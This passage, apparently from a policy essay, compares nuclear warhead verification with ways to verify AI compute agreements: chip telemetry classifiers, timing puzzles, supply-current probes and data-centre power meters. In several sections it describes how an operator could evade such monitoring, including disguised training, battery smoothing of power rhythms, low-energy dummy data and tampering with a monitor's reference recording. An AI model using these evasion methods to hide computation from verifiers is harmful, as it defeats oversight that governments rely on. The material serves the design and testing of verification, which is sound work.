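An article on AI monitoring in War on the Rocks raises a similar concern. A series of aggregate reports on chip use, each harmless by itself, might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The article proposes that monitoring should be "filterable", meaning that the inspected party can verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. According to the article, whether monitoring of AI compute can achieve this against a nation-state is conjecture.

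### Inspecting copies at random

An information barrier needs what arms control specialists call certification, which assures the host that the device will not leak sensitive information, and authentication, which assures the inspector that its answer is real. These demands conflict over who supplies the device. If the host supplies it, the inspector has reason to suspect a hidden switch that makes it always show a green light. If the inspector supplies it, the host has reason to suspect a hidden memory or transmitter.

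The inspector also cannot take the device apart after the measurement, because it may still contain the spectrum. The host has to keep the device, so the inspector would never get to examine the one whose result matters.

Building many identical copies of the measuring device makes it harder for the host to cheat by rigging it. Suppose the host builds ten and the inspector picks one at random to measure the warhead. The inspector then takes the other nine home and dismantles them, which is safe for the host because they have never been near a warhead. If the host rigged two or more copies, at least one of them is among the nine. If it rigged only one, the cheating works only if the inspector picked that copy to measure the warhead, a one in ten chance.

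The same procedure can protect the host. If the inspector builds the devices, or both sides build them together, the host can pick some copies at random and search them for transmitters before any device goes near a warhead. Both sides must then watch or seal the remaining copies so nobody can alter them between the search and the measurement.

Random selection exposes differences between copies if the examiner recognises tampering, but it does not expose a flaw that every copy shares and only one side knows about, such as a hidden function in a commercial processor. A modern chip has far too many components for an inspector to check them all. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems much more complex, and make certification and authentication difficult.

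### A test that never records the secret

The same three researchers proposed a way to avoid taking the secret measurement. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. Such a proof shows that a claim is true without disclosing anything else (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). Cryptographers normally use these proofs for computations, but *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applies the idea to a physical object.

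The test is meant to prove that an item is identical to a reference item that the inspector already accepts as a real warhead, for example because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. The test uses bubble detectors, in which passing neutrons form bubbles in a liquid or gel. The bubbles stay in place, so people can count them later without electronics. Glaser, Barak and Goldston chose these detectors to rule out snooping on electronic measurements.

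The test has four steps:

1. In private, the host preloads two arrays of detectors with bubbles that form a "negative" of the reference item's neutron image. There are many bubbles where the item blocks most neutrons and few where it lets most of them through.
2. The inspector decides at random which array goes behind the reference item and which behind the test item.
3. A source sends neutrons through each item into the array behind it, adding new bubbles to the preloaded ones.
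4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the item matches the negative, every spot has the number that would have formed with no object in the beam.

In the simulations in Glaser and Goldston (2015), that number was 5,000. Suppose the reference item lets through enough neutrons to make 1,500 bubbles at one spot. The host preloads 3,500 there, so a genuine item brings the total to about 5,000. A fake that produces 2,000 bubbles there would bring it to about 5,500. Random variation is typically about 71 bubbles (the square root of 5,000), so the 500-bubble difference would be obvious.

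The variation could reveal the secret. If the host preloaded exactly 3,500 bubbles every time, only the other 1,500 would vary, typically by about 39. After many repetitions, the inspector could calculate the 1,500 from the spread. The preload must therefore vary as neutron counts do, so that the total varies by about 71 no matter how much of it came from the warhead. Princeton University (2016) quotes the researchers' rule that "neither the signal nor the noise may carry information".

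The random choice in step 2 is meant to catch a dishonest host. A host with a fake warhead could prepare one array as a negative of the fake, but it would also need an honest array for the reference item. There is a 50% chance that the inspector swaps the arrays, which makes both counts wrong. The chance that the host escapes detection for five rounds is one in 32, or about 3%. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

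The inspector in this test handles the physical evidence and counts the bubbles, so they don't have to trust a processor as they would with an information barrier. But the evidence can show only whether the two items match, so it is raw data for that question and useless for nearly any other. For example, an inspector couldn't later use a flat image to find out how much plutonium the item contained.

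The protection also depends on the host setting the preload and positioning the item correctly. If either is wrong, the counts no longer cancel out and the image shows part of the difference, so an honest host could leak design information through poor alignment.

In the 2016 trial, researchers at Princeton and its plasma physics laboratory fired 14-million-electronvolt neutrons at arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes that stood in for the warheads. They showed that preloaded bubble detectors can make the physical comparison. They did not test a nuclear weapon, and Princeton University only proposes that such a test would leak no classified data.

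The method also needs a genuine reference item. The inspector would have to track it between inspections, because a host who replaced it with a fake could pass off any number of identical fakes. Warheads suit this approach because states build many to the same design. Training runs usually differ in their data, settings or size, so a verifier would rarely have a trusted run to compare with a new one.

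## Chip telemetry

An AI chip, much like a missile under test, measures itself so that engineers can check whether it is working properly. Unlike a missile's broadcasts, a chip's readings stay on the operator's network, so a verifier gets them only if the operator hands them over.

### What a chip measures

On Nvidia's chips, monitoring programs get these readings through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML), which Nvidia writes. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, use nine of its counters:

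- how busy the processor and its memory are, as two percentages
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between the chip and the rest of the server

These counters are always on, and reading them once a second does not measurably slow the chip. Their readings already involve some processing, because a percentage such as how busy the chip is has to be averaged over some interval, which the chip's maker chooses.

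An operator can record far more than this. *Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that helps cloud companies find faults without looking at their customers' programs. The tool takes about 150 kinds of reading from the whole server, including its ordinary processors, disks and network connections. Because a server has many processor cores and often several AI chips, these readings produce some 700 streams of numbers and 3.6 gigabytes of data a day.

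The most detailed readings come from profilers, which engineers use to find out why a program is slow. Nvidia's Nsight Compute measures each kernel separately. A kernel is a small program, such as a single matrix multiplication, that the chip runs as one step of a larger job.

| Readings | Rate | Cost | Who writes the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine NVML counters | Once a second | None measurable | Nvidia |
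| About 150 kinds of reading from the whole server | Ten times a second | 1.2% to 1.4% of ordinary processor time | Linux developers, and Nvidia for its chips |
| Detailed counters from Nsight Compute | Every kernel | The job takes 13 to 54 times as long | Nvidia |

Chen and colleagues keep about 400 of their 700 streams, discarding those that closely track another stream. This makes sense for finding faults, but a verifier would want to keep some of the overlapping streams. Power and temperature tend to rise together, for example, so somebody who forged one would have to forge the other to match.

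Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of a server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on its chips. An outsider also can't easily check how the firmware, the software built into the chip, produces the readings, because it is closed. The researchers add that even Nvidia's H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log.

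### Telling training from other work

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the nine basic counters are enough to show that a chip is training a model. They made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data centre chip. The chips trained models in 867 runs, performed inference in 352, and did other work in 185, such as physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari disguised the training in 421 of the runs.

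They then built a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into training and everything else. It takes 30 seconds of readings and calculates 166 statistics, such as the average power, how much the power varies and whether it rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A "random forest" of 400 decision trees then votes on whether the recording shows training.

Training should use more energy than inference on the same text because it takes about three times as much arithmetic. Both run the text forward through the model, but training then works backwards to calculate how to adjust the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward part. However, a power reading doesn't show how much text the chip has processed, so the amount of energy alone can't show whether the chip is training or running inference.

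The classifier also depends on how chip activity changes over time. On one type of H100, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations that did no training, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training. Someone with only a snapshot or an hourly average could therefore confuse such workloads with training, because neither shows how activity changed from moment to moment.

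The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs that it had not learned from. It wrongly reported training in 3.06% of the cases where there was none, and missed 1.1% of the real training. Rahman and Tajdari also gave it several harder tests:

| What was new to the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| The chip model | At least 99.4% accuracy |
| The kind of work, undisguised | 97.6% accuracy on average |
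| The disguise | 95.2% detection on average |
| The disguise, designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier | 43% to 87% detection |

Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. It also detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on servers where several chips worked together, which is closer to how companies train large models. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must be detecting the traffic's effects on other readings.

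The 43% to 87% result is the most relevant one for rival states. A state that wants to cheat on an agreement would try to obtain the classifier, and might well succeed if both sides had to approve it. Rahman and Tajdari call such access a disaster scenario, in which a developer has infiltrated the regulator, but it could be normal between governments that negotiate the monitoring software together.

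### Three hardware guarantees

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, because a customer controls only its own programs and the cloud company reads the counters itself. It is not reasonable when the operator is the suspect. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari say that the hardware has to provide three guarantees:

1. The monitoring program reads the counters from a source that the operator cannot tamper with.
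2. The chip signs the readings with a key built into the hardware, in a way that also prevents the operator from sending old readings again.
3. The hardware verifies the monitoring software, including the classifier, so the operator cannot replace it with a version that labels everything as inference.

Without the first two guarantees, the verifier has no record of the chip, only numbers the operator supplied. Whether it needs the third depends on what leaves the site. If the verifier receives signed readings, it can run its own classifier on its own computers and doesn't have to trust a copy at the operator's site. If it receives only verdicts, it needs all three guarantees and also has to trust whoever attests that the right software is running.

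The experiments also covered only some of the conditions a real agreement would face. No run used more than eight chips in a single server, and the largest model in the training runs had 70 billion weights. All the chips were Nvidia's, so an agreement between the United States and China would need at least one more set of experiments, on Huawei's chips. Rahman and Tajdari also say they did not test inference for many users at once. For many operators, that is probably the most common innocent reason for a busy chip, so the false-positive rate at a real site could be quite different from 3.06%.

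### Doing without trusted counters

Monfared and colleagues assume instead that neither the server nor the chip is trustworthy, so their verifier does not use the counters. It sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer with its own clock, because a chip busy with something else takes longer to reply.

One experiment used three kinds of puzzle to measure how busy a chip was. In the first, the chip tries many inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a set value. The second is a long chain of squarings, each needing the previous result, so adding processors doesn't speed it up. The third is multiplying large matrices, which occupies the same circuits that AI models use most. The puzzles slowed down by different amounts depending on which language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

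A fourth test measures memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that depends on the data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the answer takes at least 350 milliseconds longer. In one experiment, a model with 72 billion weights pushed some of the data off the chip, and the delay was detectable.

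The verifier measures the response time itself, so this method is more independent than any counter. But the measurement is narrower. It can show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but Monfared and colleagues did not test whether it can distinguish training from inference. They also did not calculate false-positive or false-negative rates, and they describe the method as providing indications, not proof.

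The three processor puzzles use extra power and noticeably slow the operator's legitimate work. The memory test has little effect on power or speed, but on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory it leaves only 20 for everything else. It would therefore suit chips that the operator has declared idle better than chips that are serving customers.

### Narrower and more detailed readings

Other researchers have tried to use fewer readings. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses only the power readings from a single chip, though at a high sampling rate. Its verifier learns the pattern produced by training Llama language models, then measures how far any new recording is from that pattern. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close to the pattern even though the verifier's training data included no Qwen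 runs. Inference was much further away.

Two other results show that the verifier's suitability depends on how the rule is worded. Training BERT, an older kind of language model, came out near the boundary, while training ResNet-50, which recognises images, came out far away. A verifier of this kind might suit a rule about large language models, but it could miss the training of a new kind of model. To change the reference pattern when the rule or the technology changes, a recipient needs the readings themselves, not only their distances from the old pattern.

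Measurements from outside the chip can be almost as informative as the chip's own counters. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites 97% accuracy from measuring the current a chip draws.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses much more detailed data, collected with Nsight Compute, to check the size of the model that a chip is running. A customer who pays a cloud company for a large model could use this to check that the answers don't come from a smaller, cheaper one. The project's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes a check for whether a model below the claimed minimum size could have produced the observed counter values. The tests set the claimed size 25% above or below the true size. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the method uses 24 counters and identifies families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy.

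Profiling makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long, so nobody could leave it on all the time. Spot checks would be more realistic. If the verifier profiled one thousandth of the work, total computing time would rise by 1.2% to 5.3%. Even this could be awkward during a large training run, because one slow chip could hold up all the rest.

| Study | What the verifier uses | What it can show | Main weakness |
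|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters, once a second | Whether a chip is training | Needs trustworthy hardware |
| Monfared and colleagues | Its own timing of puzzles | Whether a chip is busy or its memory full | No error rates |
| *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* | Power readings | Similarity to a known kind of training | One chip, few kinds of model |
| Xu and colleagues | Detailed counters for each kernel | The approximate size of a model | Far too slow for constant use |

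### A site with 100,000 chips

Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips and agrees to monitoring with the nine counters. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the site produces

9 × 86,400 × 100,000 ≈ 78 billion readings a day.

If the operator instead releases one verdict per chip every 30 seconds, "training" or "not training", the number is

2,880 × 100,000 = 288 million verdicts a day,

or 270 times fewer. The volume of data isn't a good reason for preferring the verdicts. At four bytes each, the readings would take up about 311 gigabytes a day, roughly ten times what the nuclear test ban network handles and well within the means of a government. The reason for releasing only verdicts would be secrecy.

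If an honest operator trained nothing all day, the classifier, with its false-positive rate of 3.06%, would still report training about 8.8 million times. That is an average of about 88 false positives among each chip's 2,880 verdicts. If they were spread evenly, a chip with many more "training" verdicts would stand out, but they are likely to cluster because some kinds of inference resemble training much more than others. A chip that ran one of these kinds all day could be classified as training the whole time.

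A recipient who has only the verdicts can't tell this chip from one that is breaking the rule, and can only ask the operator for an explanation. With the readings, its analysts could look for the repeating pattern of a training run, compare the chip's power use with that of other chips doing the same declared work, or check whether several chips started at the same moment.

Verifiers that keep only verdicts also lose the ability to correct mistakes later. An early version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught as little as 6% of the training that they had disguised using their knowledge of how it worked. The next version learned from examples and caught all of it. A verifier could run the new version on last year's readings and might find a violation that the old one had missed, but only if it had kept the readings as well as the verdicts.

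Someone also has to decide how confident the classifier must be before it reports training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier produces a probability, and they note that a regulator would want a low threshold that catches every run, while a cloud company would prefer a higher one that rarely flags a customer. If the recipient gets only a yes-or-no verdict, the threshold has already been applied and they can't try a different one.

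As a compromise, the operator could release the verdicts along with a hash commitment to each window of readings, then reveal the readings in a small number of windows that the verifier picks. If the verifier picked 1,000 windows a day, it would see about one in 288,000 of the readings. That could be enough to estimate the classifier's error rate at this site, but the verifier couldn't follow a suspicious chip over a whole week unless it was allowed to request every window from that chip.

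### How much the counters give away

Rahman and Tajdari call their counters "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving" because the monitoring program has no access to the model's weights, its training data or the run's settings. If the readings revealed nothing sensitive, an operator would have little reason to withhold them.

The claim is correct about access, since a temperature reading contains no training data. But an analyst can still infer things about the program from its physical effects, which is the classifier's purpose. One of its 166 statistics is meant to detect the repeating pattern of epochs, which are complete passes through the training data. An analyst who finds this pattern can also measure how long each pass takes, which the operator may not have disclosed.

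The memory counter measures how much memory is in use on the chips that run a model, which sets an upper limit on the model's size. For example, a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes if each weight takes up two bytes. The model takes up less than the total because the chips store other data too.

More detailed counters reveal more about the model being run. The *Wave* repository shows that the amount of arithmetic in the matrix multiplications varies with a model's number of layers and its hidden dimension (roughly the width of each layer), which commercial developers often keep secret. Raw performance events are enough to reconstruct how a running model arranges its data in memory, according to *reverse engineering the memory layout of gpu inference*. *Privacy-Preserving Performance Profiling of In-The-Wild GPUs* (2025) treats the readings as sensitive even when the chip's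 designer wants them only to improve the next chip, and calls for ways to share them that protect the user.

Repeated runs of a program may also be recognisable. Chen and colleagues ran the same programs several times under controlled conditions and found significant similarity between the recordings in 99.75% of the combinations of program and reading they compared. Someone with a recording of one known run might therefore be able to spot the same program elsewhere.

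Using their tool, they found from hardware readings alone that a server was fetching data from the wrong part of its memory. Fixing this shortened a DeepSeek training job by 6%. A competitor with the same readings could see how efficiently an operator runs its machines and perhaps copy its better techniques.

The readings from a whole site reveal things that no single chip does. The number of streams shows how many chips the operator has, and the quiet ones show how much capacity is spare. If 60,000 of the 100,000 chips start working in step on one day and stop 90 days later, the recipient knows when a large training run began and ended. It can also estimate how large the run was. With Shavit's figure for an H100, and the assumption that the chips reach 40% of their rated speed, the result is

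60,000 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 90 × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

A verifier needs this number under an agreement with a compute threshold, but a competitor would also like to know it about the operator's next model, months before release. No filter can remove the commercially sensitive information and keep what the verifier needs, because both are the same number.

The operator could remove more if the only question were whether a chip was training. Rahman and Tajdari describe a two-stage version of their classifier. The stage that separates training from inference ignores the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, and uses only the pattern over time. An operator might therefore rescale each chip's readings before releasing them, which would hide how much memory was in use, a clue to the model's size. The rescaled record could still count as raw data for this question. It would no longer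 help much in estimating how many operations the chip performed, and the stage that separates AI from other work would be less accurate because it uses the absolute levels.

### A public archive of readings

Both sides of an agreement would want to test a classifier on realistic data before relying on it, but little such data exists. The large AI companies run training at the relevant scale but are unlikely to publish labels showing what their chips were doing, while independent researchers can publish such labels but have only a few chips.

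A researcher who works on telling training from inference has proposed that publicly funded computing centres record their chips' telemetry, label it with what the chips were doing and put it in an open archive. Switzerland could go first. Its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and the developers of Apertus, a language model trained on it, have already published the model's weights and training data, so there is less to protect. Other countries' centres could join later, and the archive could add network, power and electromagnetic measurements. It might eventually grow into an international body that sets measurement standards.

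The model for this is Galmon, a network of volunteers who monitor Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, outsiders had no independent way to see what was happening. Within about two months, the volunteers had built a network of receivers that reconstructs the satellites' orbits and clocks. They could do this because the satellites broadcast their signal to everyone and the European Union publishes the signal's format.

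The proposal includes several objections to its own idea. Chips do not broadcast anything, so an operator has to record the readings and choose to release them. Nobody was trying to fool the Galmon volunteers, whereas an operator that breaks an agreement would try to fool its verifier, and today's counters can't prevent that. Voluntary participation would mostly expose centres that nobody is worried about. It could even do harm, if a company took part to look cooperative and governments then decided that voluntary monitoring was enough.

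The author replies that the archive would be a shared body of evidence about real computing centres, not a means of catching anyone, and that researchers could start collecting it before the secure hardware exists. This seems a fair defence. Rival states could each train a classifier on the same public recordings and compare error rates, so neither would have to take the other's word for how well the method works. The recordings would also show whether Rahman and Tajdari's results hold for thousands of chips instead of eight.

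An operator that planned to cheat could also use an open archive to learn what a classifier is likely to detect. The drop in detection from an average of 95% to between 43% and 87% suggests that such knowledge is valuable. States could share only the recordings and keep their final classifiers secret, but each would then have to run its own classifier on the other's readings, which is possible only if the readings leave the site.

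## Data centre power draw and other signals measured outside the chip

A verifier that does not trust a chip's own counters can measure the chip's activity from outside. Computation uses electricity and turns almost all of it into heat, so the verifier can measure one or the other at every stage from the chip's supply cable to the cooling equipment on the roof. Measurements taken farther from the chip depend less on the operator's help, but they are usually slower and provide less information about the computation.

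| Place | Who can take the measurement | Typical time between readings |
|---|---|---|
| Supply cable of one chip | Somebody with access to the inside of the server | Down to a ten-millionth of a second |
| Power supply of a rack | The operator, or a verifier with its own meter on site | A fraction of a second to a minute |
| Main supply of the site | The operator, or a verifier with its own meter on site | A fraction of a second to a minute |
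| Grid connection | The electricity company | Often 15 or 30 minutes, for billing |
| Satellite image | Anybody who owns a satellite or buys the images | Hours to weeks |

Only satellite observations can be collected without anyone's permission. An electricity company could share its readings without asking the data centre's operator, but a government that wanted to hide a site could forbid this. A site with its own generators might barely appear in the company's records.

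### The rhythm of training

A large training run repeats the same step many thousands of times, which makes a site's power draw rise and fall in a repeating cycle, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power before the next step begins. Because they have to wait for one another, their power drops at the same time. Each cycle takes about a second. According to the published figures behind the paper's model, calculation takes up 55% to 80% of the cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

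Inference for many users has no shared rhythm of this kind. Servers keep adding requests and dropping finished ones, so the amount of work changes from step to step. Reading a prompt also takes more power than generating the answer, and prompts arrive at irregular times.

Averaging power readings can hide the difference between training and inference. If a site draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds of each training step and 70 MW for the other 0.3 seconds, a meter that averages over exactly one second would read 91 MW every time, just as it would for inference at a steady 91 MW.

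Power draw averaged over a minute should still show when a run starts, stops or crashes. Hourly averages blur short interruptions, but might show whether the load follows users' daily habits, as inference load often does. An annual total shows none of this, since 216 gigawatt-hours could mean 100 MW for 90 days or just under 25 MW all year.

### A probe on one chip

The most detailed measurements come from the power cables of a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200. The coil picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples a second. The chip trained and ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, and did 25 other kinds of work, such as sorting numbers. A classifier distinguished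 training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data.

The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights, which it doesn't do during inference. Memory speed limits this part of the training step, so the processor does less work and draws less power.

Gargiulo and Kulp write that a verifier can observe the current without the operator's cooperation. This is true in that the operator cannot forge the reading in software and can alter it only by changing the computation. But somebody still has to attach the coil, and Gargiulo and Kulp accept that a verifier would need physical access and probably a continuous presence on site.

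They also disguised training in four ways, which reduced its speed by 28% to 69%. When tested on each disguise after training on the others, a classifier detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which hides brief updates to a small set of added weights in long stretches of inference, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%.

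The inference recordings cover only prompt reading, not answer generation, so they leave out much of what a real service does. The classifiers also had trouble with new recordings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson tested two versions published by Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings of an H200. The version trained on disguised workloads classified every recording of prompt reading as training. The other version rarely made that mistake, but it completely missed one run in which training and inference shared the chip.

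Kimpson's own method needs no examples of cheating. The verifier records the work that the operator declares and later flags anything that looks different. He tested this on 23.4 hours of recordings of a small model with 168 million weights. The method detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm means only that the work was undeclared, so a physics simulation could trigger it too.

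The monitor's weak point is its reference recording, much as the reference warhead is the weak point in warhead verification. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second windows of declared work. When he added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the recording, the monitor missed the hardest hidden run entirely. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the verifier would not have noticed the added training. He concludes that the verifier has to watch the recording being made and later test the monitor with work that closely resembles what a cheater would run.

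Work on other sensors is at an earlier stage. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a research funding proposal, describes a plan to record heat, sound and magnetic fields beside six consumer chips, but has no results yet.

### Meters for servers and whole sites

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. They took one reading a minute from the rack's power supply.

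| Work | Median power |
|---|---|
| None | 1.86 kW |
| Training an image classifier, 512 images at a time | 4.68 kW |
| Training the same classifier, 4,096 images at a time | 6.26 kW |
| Training a language model with 13 billion weights | 7.92 kW |
| Stress test of the AI chips | 7.97 kW |
| Stress test of the AI chips and ordinary processors | 8.43 kW |

These readings make it easy to tell a busy server from an idle one. But the stress test of the AI chips, which trains nothing, drew almost exactly as much power as the language model, so power level alone cannot show that a server is training.

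*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) combines these data with recordings from training on several servers. Deep networks' power draw alternated between high and low, like a square wave, while shallow image networks drew nearly constant power. A verifier that relied on dips in power could miss the shallow networks, but these matter little to an agreement about large language models.

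Detailed measurements of whole sites are proprietary, so Kimpson and his two co-authors simulated them. Their detector follows the training rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, or with averaging over a full second, detection fell to about a third.

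An operator can blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. In the simulations, the most effective version hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a verifier that kept watching caught 87% of such runs within a day. In an experiment with a small model, Kimpson and colleagues found that training with the disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

Energy storage might be a better way to hide training. The operator could charge a battery whenever the chips exchange results and discharge it while they calculate, which would make the site's load look flat without slowing training. Installing storage would not prove bad intent, because the swings in power already cause problems for electricity grids and an operator might want to smooth them for that reason. The verifier would then need a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage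 itself.

### From energy to computation

A meter that is too slow to show the rhythm can still limit how much computation took place. Take a site that draws 100 MW for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

100,000,000 × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules

Suppose it uses H100s that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and need 1.4 kW each, including their share of the servers, network and cooling. The site can then run about 71,000 chips. If they reach 40% of their rated speed, the total is

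71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Newer chips get more computation out of the same energy. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is rated at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a rack of 72 draws roughly 120 kW. Adding 20% for cooling and losses gives about 2 kW per chip, so a site drawing 100 MW could run 50,000 of them.

| Chips | 40% of rated speed | Full speed | Full speed with 8-bit numbers |
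|---|---|---|---|
| 71,000 H100s | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| 50,000 GB200 chips | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 9.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ |

The figures at 40% are estimates. To get an upper bound, a verifier has to assume the chips run at full speed, because a cheating operator might run them more efficiently than expected. It also has to allow for number formats with fewer bits, which let each operation take less time and energy. For the same site, the upper bound for GB200 chips is nearly nine times the original estimate for H100s.

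The calculation uses only the total energy, so a monthly average works as well as 10 million samples a second. A second paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, shows that the shape of the power trace doesn't tighten the limit if the energy per operation can vary freely. But a site's total energy, like a single chip's, doesn't show whether the work was training.

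The energy per operation varies widely. On an Nvidia A100, an older chip, the three researchers measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format. At those rates, 7.8 × 10¹⁴ joules could power anywhere from 4 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ operations, even before subtracting the energy for cooling. A run's settings also affect how much energy it uses. Latif and colleagues trained their image classifier for the same number of passes through the same data in both tests, but used 123 kilowatt-hours with the small batches and 30 with the large ones.

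If the operator is honest, a verifier can calibrate the estimate on known workloads. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports an average error of 4.5% on a small Nvidia board after calibration. It did not test the case where an operator tries to mislead the verifier.

Kimpson and his co-authors considered an operator who hides extra work from a verifier measuring energy use. In their scenario, the verifier has confirmed that the declared work ran, and in which number format. The operator can still run this work on data that takes less energy to process, such as long rows of zeros, and use the saved energy for hidden work. Total energy use looks normal because the verifier has to allow for data that takes more energy. In tests on an A100, the hidden work reached 41% of what the chip could have done in the whole period in the declared format. The theoretical worst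 case was 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster format.

If the verifier also repeats the declared work on its own chips, the worst case falls to 34%, and further assumptions about the hidden work and idle power reduce it to 5.9%. But Kimpson and colleagues note that this requires knowing the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can currently determine with confidence. They also took their energy readings from the chip's own counter, so a meter outside the chip would probably give a looser limit.

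### What detailed readings reveal about a model

The readings that best identify a workload are also the most dangerous to hand over. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical side channels to recover the structure and weights of neural networks and to reconstruct users' text. Such attacks often need favourable conditions, but a recipient who keeps the recordings can try again as better methods appear. An operator therefore has good reason to refuse to share the full signed recordings, even though they would come close to passing the three tests for a raw record.

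Data volume is also an obstacle here, unlike with the nine counters. At two bytes per sample, 10 million samples a second produce 1.7 terabytes a day for one chip and 173 petabytes a day for 100,000 chips.

The parties could agree to remove the signal's highest frequencies. Most of the useful information lies below 20,000 cycles a second, and Gargiulo and Kulp still reached about 95% accuracy with 256 times fewer samples. If both sides fixed the filter in advance, the filtered recordings could still count as raw data for determining whether a chip was training. But Gargiulo and Kulp did not measure how much an attacker could still learn about the model from the filtered signal.

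A site meter that takes a few readings a second is much safer, because it measures the combined power draw of thousands of chips. Its readings show when a training run starts and ends, as the chips' own counters do, but also how long each step takes. Step length depends on the size of the model, the hardware and how the operator divides the work between chips, so a competitor could use it to narrow down some of these.

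### What outsiders can find out today

AI companies have become less open about their energy use, so outsiders have to estimate it. Latif and colleagues attribute the change partly to commercialisation, which made details of how companies run their hardware a possible competitive advantage.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses permits, company documents and satellite images to catalogue large AI data centres. The catalogue includes only sites that public sources can confirm, and according to *How to Catch a GPU*, these sites have 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not always show where it is.

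Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in an image. Its size also gives an idea of the site's maximum power draw, since it has to remove the heat the site produces. The actual draw may be much lower, for instance if half the halls are still empty.

*How to Catch a GPU* considers satellites reliable for finding sites above about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Based on the H100 figures above, a 10 MW site running at 40% of rated speed would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks. An agreement with a similar threshold would therefore need other ways to find smaller sites.

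EU rules from 2023 and 2024 require data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment to report figures once a year, including total energy use, the share used by computing equipment, water use and waste heat. The European Commission publishes totals for groups of sites but keeps each site's figures confidential. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, and these are among the sites a rival state would most want to know about. A single site's annual energy total would be enough to calculate an upper limit on its computation, but not to tell when the computation happened.

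Grid operators ask for different information because they need to plan supply and prevent blackouts. A 2025 Texas law requires large new customers, generally those of 75 MW or more, to disclose their backup generators and install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their supply in an emergency. Grid operators learn from such rules how much power a site may demand, but not what its chips compute.

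### How far these signals resemble seismic waves

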